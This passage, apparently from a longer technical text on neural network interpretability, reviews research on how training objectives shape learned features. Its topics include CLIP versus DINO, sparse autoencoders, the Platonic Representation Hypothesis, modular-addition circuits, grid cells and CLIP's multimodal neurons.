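MAE's results also show why a probe on one layer can mislead. A linear probe on the final layer classified 67.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly for MAE, compared with 77.8% for DINO and 76.3% for MoCo-V3. When the probe had access to every layer, accuracy rose to 70.1% for MAE but fell by about half a percentage point for the other two. So MAE had learned more about the classes than a linear probe could read from its final layer.

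### Reading text without captions

The ability to read printed words plausibly comes from captions, because a caption often repeats the words on a sign or book cover. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images. Linear probes performed about equally well on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP was better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%).

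The team then looked for pairs of images that one model treated as similar and the other did not. Pairs that only CLIP treated as similar tended to share a kind of object or printed text, while those that only DINO treated as similar tended to share colours or style. As a check, the team made images each containing a different letter or digit. The average cosine between these images was 0.71 in CLIP and 0.88 in DINO, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.50 and 0.48. That difference is too small to support the team's claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns, but it suggests that the gap for characters isn't just because CLIP's vectors are more spread out in general.

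When they connected each image encoder to a language model, the CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly and the DINO version 40.0%. With a different language model, the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8. When they kept the captions but replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, which judges each image–caption pair separately, the average over all 20 question sets hardly changed, from 41.4% to 40.8%. This result and Goh and colleagues' remark about the early CLIP variant with a language-modelling loss both suggest that having captions matters more than the exact loss.

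Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, ran a similar comparison with two billion web images. They trained CLIP on the images and captions, and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on the images alone. They called their image-only models Web-DINO. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to Llama-3 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. These are the scores, in percent, for encoders with two billion parameters:

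| Encoder | Training images | All 16 tasks | Text and chart tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | Only those containing text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

At this size, captions gave CLIP a clear advantage on text. But CLIP improved little beyond three billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving. With seven billion parameters and eight billion training examples, Web-DINO caught up with a CLIP model of the same size on text and charts. An image-only loss can therefore produce this ability from the same images, though it takes a larger model and more training. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the many labels, signs and diagrams in web images. A model that has to match two views of the same poster can use the letters on it.

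The results with filtered images support that explanation, but the comparison with CLIP changes the data as well as the loss, because Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images. They also chose those images with a model that had learned from language. The largest gain was on questions about charts, where the score rose from 23.3% to 47.5%. On OCRBench, another of the four text benchmarks, even the model trained on the most heavily filtered images scored 29.4%, below CLIP's 32.9%.

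The choice of image-only loss also mattered. When Fan and colleagues trained MAE on the same images, it beat Web-DINO on text and charts at every size but did worse on other tasks. This is consistent with MAE's loss, which rewards the network for keeping fine detail.

None of these scores show whether an image-only model has anything like unit 244. To answer a question about a sign, the encoder only has to make the sign's letters distinguishable, because the language model can learn to connect them with words. Unit 244 links the printed word to the picture inside CLIP's image encoder, and captions might still be necessary to form that link.

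### Features that models share

A comparison of individual features comes closer to answering this question. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each step, the method picks a model i at random, converts its activity into a few active features, and reconstructs the activity of all three models from those features. The loss is

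Σ_j ‖ A_j − Ψ_i(A_i) D_j ‖,

where A_j is model j's activity, Ψ_i is the encoder for model i, and D_j is the list of feature directions in model j. A feature for dogs' faces therefore has one direction in each model, and researchers can check whether it becomes active on the same images in all three.

To find out which models use a feature, the team took the share p_i of its activations that came from each model and calculated

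H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 3.

H is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three models, about 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had an H of about 1, and another large group had an H of around 0.6. The shared features included colours, textures, dogs' faces and animals with open mouths.

A high H doesn't mean that a feature responds to the same things in every model, since H only compares how often the feature is active. On average, only 27% of a feature's activations in DINOv2 coincided with activations in both other models, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the supervised model. Activations coincided much more often for the features that contributed most to the reconstruction.

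A few features were active in only one model. In DINOv2, these included features that responded to converging lines of perspective, tilted views and the corners of boxes. In SigLIP, one feature responded to the shape of a star and to the word "star", and another to musical instruments and written notes. The SigLIP features are what one would expect from a loss that matches images with captions, and they resemble unit 244.

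However, the three models had different training data, so the star feature could come from SigLIP's captions or from a larger number of images with words in them. The method also favours shared features, because they lower the reconstruction error for all the models at once. Only 23% to 38% of its features closely matched one from a sparse autoencoder trained on a single model. *SPARC* (2025), which proposes a successor to the method, adds that choosing the encoder at random can make a feature activate inconsistently across models. Some apparent differences between models may therefore come from the autoencoder.

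### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The shared features may mean that the choice of loss matters less as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT, makes this argument, proposing that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

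They also derive the endpoint for an idealised world. Suppose the world is a sequence of separate events, and that each event z has exactly one image x and one text y, which no other event shares. Two images then occur close together in time exactly as often as the two events behind them, and the same holds for the two texts. It follows that

PMI(x_a, x_b) = PMI(z_a, z_b) = PMI(y_a, y_b).

The contrastive optimum is again PMI plus a constant, so a learner trained to recognise which images occur close together arrives at the first of these quantities, and one trained on texts arrives at the last. The two would learn the same table of similarities, even if neither was trained on the other's data. To illustrate this, Huh and colleagues computed how often colours occur together in photographs. The resulting arrangement of colours roughly matched those in language models and human perception.

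The proof requires images and texts to correspond one to one, but a photograph can have many captions and a caption can fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the experience of watching a total eclipse, which language may fail to convey, and a belief in free speech, which is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information two kinds of input share may set an upper limit on convergence.

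The argument also assumes that both learners use the same rule for what counts as occurring together. The proof uses closeness in time, whereas SimCLR pairs distorted copies of one image and CLIP pairs images with captions. Even with perfect information about the world, these rules would give different tables of PMI. The proof therefore shows that the kind of input may not matter for a given pairing rule. It doesn't show that every contrastive loss leads to the same representation, and it doesn't cover a loss such as MAE's.

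Huh and colleagues compared separately trained image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others closest to it in the image model and the ten whose captions were closest to its caption in the language model. The alignment score is the share of pictures the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

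### How much of the convergence is real

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the score measures only broad similarity. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree because the collection contains no closer match. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle for an image model, but a caption mentioning the same make for a language model. With 15 million images instead of 1,024, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models with the same kind of input stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

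Some of that fall comes from the measure itself. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter. Koepke and colleagues also found that the score stays stable if the number of neighbours is kept at 1% of the collection's size. But the stricter test applies to every pair of models, and two vision models still agree under it, so the fall does reflect a difference between image and language models, though only in fine detail.

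Different measures of similarity also give different results for the same models. Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed captions of ImageNet photographs and measured how similar these models were to vision models. By CKA, the similarity was 83% to 92% of that between pairs of vision models. By representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the rank order of all the pairwise distances, it was only 51% to 58%. CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the activity varies most. With only the top three directions, the RSA score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest.

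*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores by comparing them with scores for randomly paired inputs. After this correction, image and language models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in exactly how close they were. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in these tests covered about 1% of the data, so they measure broad categories too.

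Caption quality complicates all of these results. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, and that captions longer than 100 to 250 words bring little improvement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. In its tests, separately trained image and language models could align better than models trained to match images with text, though still far less than pairs of models that take the same kind of input. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats the choice of a single caption as measurement noise. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with images than every language model with seven billion parameters in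 the study. After a correction for the noise, the encoder fell behind one family of those models on a video dataset. A trend across models may therefore partly reflect how well each one handles poor captions.

Accurate models can also have dissimilar representations, as Ciernik and colleagues found for many pairs of models on ImageNet. On narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers, accurate models tended to have similar representations. One possible reason for the difference is that varied photographs offer more ways to recognise an object, for example from its background. The nearly equal ImageNet scores of Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO models are therefore weak evidence that the two models have the same features.

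The broad convergence that remains still matters for explanations based on a particular loss. DINOv2 learned without captions, so its feature for dogs' faces can't merely mark images that have similar captions. If CLIP has the same feature, the caption loss may be enough to produce it but isn't necessary. Anyone who argues that the feature doesn't really represent dogs' faces in either model needs an explanation that covers both losses, and the dogs in the training images may well be what the two have in common.

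The common cause could also be similar training data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and Koepke and colleagues consider agreement about broad categories unsurprising given how much internet data overlaps. Huh and colleagues cite some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi used a single learned layer to join part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and the combined network still worked well. But both collections consist of photographs people took, so they share a great deal even if no image appears in both.

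Training on captions is still the best explanation for features that join a word with a picture. A shared sparse autoencoder for Liu and colleagues' matched CLIP and DINO models would test this explanation more directly, because both models learned from the same 10 million images. If the star feature appeared only in CLIP, a difference in training images could not be the reason.

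## When the same objective yields different features

The result of that comparison could still be due to chance. If the star feature appeared in a matched CLIP model but not in DINO, a second CLIP model trained from different random starting weights might also lack it, since some CLIP models have neurons that others don't. If the loss and the data determine the features, networks that share both should learn the same features. This is easiest to check on tasks much simpler than captioning, where researchers know exactly what the network has to compute.

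### Why networks add with waves

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to pick their sum modulo p from p possible answers. Trained networks usually represent the numbers with Fourier features, which are waves such as cos(2πkj/p). Here j is the number, and the frequency k is how many cycles the wave completes between 0 and p.

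Waves suit the task because, if p is prime, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding the cosines for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one, or 29 and −0.5 when p = 59.

The classification loss alone doesn't require any of this. In the networks studied here, scaling up the weights of any network that gets every sum right can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever its features are. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, therefore added a small penalty on the size of the weights. The best network then has the largest margin for the size of its weights, where the margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, on the sum where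 that gap is smallest. They proved that if the network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each of which squares its input, every solution with the largest margin has a single frequency per neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron. Other solutions fit all the sums without waves, but with a smaller margin.

This is one of the most complete predictions of features from an objective, but the objective includes the weight penalty, and the proof depends on the architecture. The theorem also uses an unusual penalty, though networks with ordinary ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) and an ordinary penalty learned waves too.

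The theorem doesn't predict which neuron gets which frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 512 neurons with p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. For a simplified version of the network, He and colleagues prove that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and that the one with the largest initial size and the best initial alignment between the neuron's input and output weights outgrows the others. So a different random start can give the same neuron a different frequency, even though the full set of frequencies is predictable.

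### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can also share these waves but combine them differently. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer adds by rotating around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the Clock algorithm and reported that very similar networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza.

Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock adds the angles using the trigonometric identities

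cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

This gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. Answer 1 scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.87.

The Pizza instead averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. All pairs that sum to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. But the scores are smaller, because they are multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, about 0.26. Answer 1 scores 0.26 and its neighbours 0.22. The method fails for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint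 is the centre.

The Clock algorithm multiplies the inputs together, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. A Pizza network uses several circles with different frequencies to make up for the pairs it gets wrong. One network with p = 59 got 32.8% of the sums right when only one circle was kept, and 91.4% when three were kept.

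Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, from none (a fixed, uniform pattern) to all of it. Networks tended towards the Pizza when they had less attention and towards the Clock when they had more. Wider networks needed more attention to favour the Clock. All the networks had perfect accuracy on sums they had not seen, so it was impossible to tell from their answers which algorithm they used.

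Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular number vectors, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or Lissajous-like curves. The test for a circle required the first four components to match perfect waves almost exactly, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular vectors.

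### Are they the same algorithm?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

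In the networks, each frequency likewise narrows down the answer by giving high scores to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle. Only the right answer scores highly on every frequency. The groups are usually approximate, since a prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They prove that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer from the rest with high probability. In their experiments, single waves described first-layer neurons well in both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures and in plain networks without attention.

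This shows that the networks share a general strategy, but the Clock and the Pizza could still be two ways of carrying it out. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The networks also differed in how many features they learned. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned all of the roughly p/2 frequencies, but adding trained number vectors or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

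The number of frequencies also affects how many dimensions the answers occupy. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that neural collapse, a theory about the final layers of classifiers, predicts that the answers spread out over p − 1 dimensions, whereas many networks place them on a circle in two dimensions. The prediction holds for a network that learns all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, because each frequency takes up two dimensions, but it fails for networks that learn only a few.

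Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure Clock does not occur in practice. They model a first-layer neuron's input as

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the shifts of the two waves. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the points for all pairs (a, b) fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. In the networks they trained, the shifts were nearly equal with or without trainable attention. When they analysed the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in one of its groups of neurons, and the points formed the Pizza's disc.

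That is good evidence against the Clock as a description of the first layer. The two published examples still differed elsewhere. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza model, but much less in the Clock model. Architecture also still changed the geometry. A network that receives the two number vectors side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus, so they count both as the same family of shapes.

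The safest label for a wave-like unit in such a network is the most general one, that it tracks position on a cycle. Every group's evidence supports that label. A claim about how the network uses the unit needs separate evidence, because careful researchers reached different conclusions about the algorithm after studying networks with the same loss, data and accuracy, and very similar waves.

### Grid cells

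Neuroscientists have argued for longer about whether an objective explains a feature. Grid cells are neurons in the brains of mammals that fire when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They come in groups called modules, and cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Experiments link grid cells to path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements.

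Several groups trained recurrent networks to path integrate and found units with lattice-like responses. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that hexagonal grids arise in networks that learn this task "under simple biologically plausible constraints". If they are right, the grids would be an example of a feature that can be predicted from the task.

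Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how general the result was by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its current position. Most learned to do this with an error below 10 centimetres. Few developed grids, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed a threshold. They had also concentrated their search on settings that had produced grids before.

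Whether grids appeared depended on how the networks had to express their position. Grids did not appear when the target output was a pair of coordinates, or a set of units that each respond to one place with a response that falls off as a Gaussian (a bell curve). They appeared when each unit's response had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and then only for a narrow range of response shapes. The width of the peak also set the grid spacing, so the spacing could not be predicted from the task alone.

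The mathematics is close to that of the month circle. If the similarity between two positions in the target code depends only on the distance between them, the main components are again waves, and the network's hidden units pick up the strongest. For a target made by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one, the strength of a wave with frequency k is, in one dimension and up to a constant,

S(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k² / 2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k² / 2),

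where α and σ are the heights and widths of the central peak (E) and the inhibition (I). With α_E = 1, σ_E = 1, α_I = 0.5 and σ_I = 2, the strength is 0 at k = 0, about 0.47 at k = 1 and about 0.14 at k = 2. One spacing therefore dominates. Without the inhibition, the three values are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the strongest "wave" is the flat one and no lattice is favoured. For the months, the similarities came from how people write. Here they came from the researchers' choice of target.

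Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, describing both the inhibitory ring and non-negative activity as essential in their theory. All three architectures they trained developed square grids with broad targets, irregular patterns when the targets had an inhibitory ring, and hexagonal grids when activity also had to be non-negative. One of the three does no path integration, which suggests that the hexagons come from the target code and the constraint on activity rather than from the task of tracking position.

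Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly to the criticism. According to their opponents, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, they argued that the theory already explained the failures, that grids are robust to the width of the target, and that Gaussian targets can produce lattices with the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that Sorscher's group had varied the width only from 11 to 13 centimetres, while they themselves had varied it from 8 to 20 and seen grids disappear. The lattices from Gaussian targets were square, and depended on a different architecture that randomly switches off half of its grid units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced or removed this step, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked its position as well as before.

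In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) side with neither camp completely. They don't think the need for particular settings is fatal, because the brain could have those settings. They find it more serious that nobody has observed place-responsive cells with the required ring of inhibition. Yet they think path integration explains an important part of the pattern. If all the cells in a module have the same lattice with different shifts, then the currently active cell and the direction the animal moves determine which cell comes next, wherever the animal is. Models that only encode position efficiently tend to produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which animals don't have. According to the review, models can reproduce several aligned modules if they combine path integration with a precise code for position and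 limits on neural activity.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the objective. The target code is part of the loss, so networks with different targets share a task but not, strictly speaking, a loss. Networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights, give cleaner evidence that the same objective can yield different features. In one series of 1,086 runs, one network developed better grids than the standard successful target produces, while two others with the same settings but different seeds did poorly.

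Nearly all of these networks encode position, which was predictable because the task requires it. A probe for position would succeed on most of them, but predicting the tuning of single units is far riskier. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete also caution against inferring the objective from the features. Several losses can share a solution, so finding grid cells in both a network and a brain doesn't show that the two have the same objective.

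*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) draws a more worrying conclusion from networks that have the same output but very different internal structures. It proposes that training towards a specific objective by gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, the network handles what should be one piece of information in several redundant ways. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent affect each other. The broad similarities between vision models give some reason to doubt that this hypothesis holds everywhere. If it holds for a given model, a feature labelled "Spider-Man" might cover only some of the cases in which the model deals with Spider-Man, even if every example a researcher looks at fits the label.

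### Two sparse autoencoders, one model

In large models, researchers mostly find features with sparse autoencoders, which have a loss of their own. A common version is

‖**a** − Σ f_i **d**_i‖² + λ Σ |f_i|,

where **a** is the model's activity, **d**_i is the direction of candidate feature i, f_i ≥ 0 is how active it is, and λ sets the price of activity. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using little activity to achieve it. Another version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Neither version rewards a feature for matching a concept, or for being something the model uses.

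In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For one MLP of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds. They saw similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with the penalty above, even at the same sparsity. The language model was identical each time, so the disagreement can't come from anything it learned. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses.

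Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial properties of the text. Counting shared features therefore exaggerates the disagreement between runs, because it weights rare features as heavily as important ones.

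They also found that the unstable features, as a group, occupied much the same region of the space in every run. This can happen when, for example, activity is spread evenly in all directions around a plane. A set of perpendicular directions in the plane then reconstructs the activity as well as the same set rotated by 20 degrees, so the random start decides which set the autoencoder learns. Curves may make features unstable in a similar way. The features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku each covered a stretch of a continuous curve, and another run could plausibly divide the curve at different places. A feature such as "between 35 and 55 characters" would then be specific to one autoencoder, even though the curve is part of the model.

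The practical remedy is to train several autoencoders before relying heavily on a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from different runs, which gave them more stable autoencoders that explained as much of the variance. A feature that appears in only one run may still correspond to something real, but we should be less confident about its exact boundaries, and therefore its label.

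### Features without training

A feature can be stable and easy to label even if the model's training did not produce it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. In automated interpretability, a language model typically describes a feature from text that activates it, and the feature scores well if the description predicts where else it will be active. These scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

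A transformer with random weights still starts with a different vector for every token, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing all the differences. Text also has its own regularities, since most words are rare and many occur together. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active on "Monday" in an untrained model. The label would accurately describe the inputs, but the feature would not come from the next-token loss or from anything the model had learned about Mondays.

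The result limits what a high score can prove, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Two features can be equally easy to describe and still differ in what they respond to. A direction for one word needs little more than the token's vector, while a direction that responds to the same idea in English, in French and in a paraphrase with no words in common would be much harder to get from random weights. An average score over thousands of features can hide that difference.

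An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for objective-based explanations. If the same feature appears in both copies, the training loss isn't needed to explain it. If it appears only in the trained copy, the loss may explain it. Steering adds a check that labels can't provide, because an untrained model has no sensible behaviour for a "Monday" direction to change.

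## CLIP's neurons and what caption matching explains

Researchers have labelled many of CLIP's units, so we can test the explanation from captions on many features besides unit 244. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* covers four versions of CLIP and concentrates on a mid-sized one called RN50-x4. RN50-x4's image encoder is a convolutional network, which computes the same set of units at every position of a grid over the picture. The layer Goh and colleagues studied has about 2,560 units.

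### How the team labelled the units

Besides each unit's strongest photographs and a feature visualisation, the team looked at the English words that activated it most when printed as pictures. A single visualisation tends to be a muddle if a unit responds to several sorts of picture. The team therefore steered the image towards a theme, such as faces or buildings, by maximising

f(g(x)) + **w** · ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ),

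where g(x) is the activity that image x produces at an earlier layer, f turns that activity into the unit's response, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and **w** holds the weights of a linear probe for the theme.

The team sampled 50 units and could interpret 76% of them. Another 18% were polysemantic, though their separate parts made sense, and the team could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%. The classification also depends on the team's own judgement of what made sense.

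They studied a few units more carefully, collecting images across the whole range of activation, including images that suppressed the unit. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The resulting plots show what a response of a given strength usually indicates, but not how often the unit misses something it should detect.

### People, emotions and regions

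The best-studied unit responds to Donald Trump. The team labelled about 650 images for it and measured activation in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures and effigies. The unit also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Across photographs of 11 well-known people giving speeches, its response roughly matched how closely the team thought each person was associated with Trump.

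Some images push the unit's activation below zero, including pictures of Nicki Minaj, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelled set had only four images about Black or gay rights, so the team collected 20 more from a web search. Most of these produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero.

Trump is the only person for whom the team found a unit in every model. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, and the network represents them with combinations of units.

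Dozens of other units respond to emotions. One responds to smiles and to the printed word "joy". Another responds to "OMG!" and to surprise, even when most of the face is hidden. The units also respond to expressions in drawings and animals. Goh and colleagues point out that these units detect cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what anyone in the picture feels.

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units. To find out how the network handles the others, the team approximated the score of an image and a caption as

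score ≈ **x**_img · W **x**_text / ( ‖**x**_img‖ ‖**x**_text‖ ),

where **x**_img lists the activity of the image units, **x**_text is the caption's vector and W is a fixed table of weights. For a caption such as "I feel jealous", W **x**_text then gives the weight of each image unit. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. These sums are somewhat tidier than the raw weights, because the team removed units that respond to letter pairs. But they also tested them by artificially raising the main unit for each emotion on a blank image, and the score of the matching emotion word went up.

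The team estimates that at least 4% of the units respond to particular regions of the world. A typical region unit responds to the names of countries and cities, and to local buildings, clothing, wildlife and faces. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. The team labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, while those of medium strength were mostly to people of African descent.

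The remaining families include religions, holidays, brands, art styles, colours and counting. A classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that used only about three units per class had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is low by modern standards but high for so few units.

### From captions to topics

According to Goh and colleagues' explanation, either the text encoder gives up its topic features or the image encoder builds visual counterparts. The explanation doesn't establish which, but the contrastive optimum partly does. If pictures contain any evidence about a topic, a network that uses it will have a lower loss than one that ignores it, so we should expect visual counterparts for topics that people both write about and photograph.

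The team prefers the description "topic features" and avoids "concept neurons". The two terms imply different groupings. A topic feature for France would respond to Paris and the French language, whereas a feature for a kind of thing would group France with other countries.

One of the team's demonstrations is relevant here, though they used it for a different purpose. They rendered words as images, ran them through CLIP's image encoder and looked for each word's nearest neighbours. For "France", the neighbours included "French", "Paris" and "Notre". In an older static word embedding, they were Austria, Belgium, Germany and other European names. In this example, CLIP groups words by topic more clearly than the word embedding does. It also groups them partly by spelling, since the list includes "Francis" and "Pairs". The team published only three such comparisons, so this evidence is suggestive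 at best.

### What the topic account explains well

The Trump unit also responds to Mike Pence, though more weakly than to Trump. A topic feature should do this, because captions under photographs of Pence often mention Trump. A detector for Trump's face alone should not. But a concept of Trump might well include the people around him, so the response alone doesn't show which description is better. The caption account would have stronger support if the frequency of "Trump" in the captions of each person's photographs predicted the whole ranking of the unit's responses to different people. Goh and colleagues compared the ranking only with intuition.

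The Ghana unit's two regimes follow more closely from the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one caption in 10,000 mentions Ghana, and that such a caption accompanies half of all pictures of Ghana's flag and one in 500 portraits of people of African descent. The best scores for a caption about Ghana are then log(0.5 / 0.0001) ≈ 8.5 for the flag and log(0.002 / 0.0001) ≈ 3.0 for the portrait. If the unit's strength tracks these scores, flags will dominate its strongest responses, and portraits will dominate the middle because there are far more of them. Goh and colleagues suggest the same reason, that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of a person, while a flag is strong evidence but rare.

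Several of CLIP's odd responses reflect what people write about a thing rather than the thing itself. The combination of units that responds to Russia on a map also responds strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that white nationalists in the United States took up and that Russia allegedly promoted. The team's impression is that Russians wouldn't see the frog as a symbol of their country. An angel unit responds to California on a map, presumably because of Los Angeles. Part of what represents "embarrassed" is a unit for the years 2000 to 2012, which is easier to predict from what people write under old photographs of themselves than from the nature of embarrassment. When the team compared printed words, the closest to "Terrorist", apart from words containing "terror", was "Muslims", with a cosine of 0.52, an association that comes from the text CLIP learned from and is not part of the definition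 of terrorism.

CLIP's handling of foreign languages is also consistent with caption matching. One unit responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the captions to be in English. Text in scripts such as Japanese or Arabic activates the units for the region, but the team found no case in which CLIP connected the words with their meaning. An English caption for a photograph of a Japanese street sign will often mention Japan, and much less often translate the sign.

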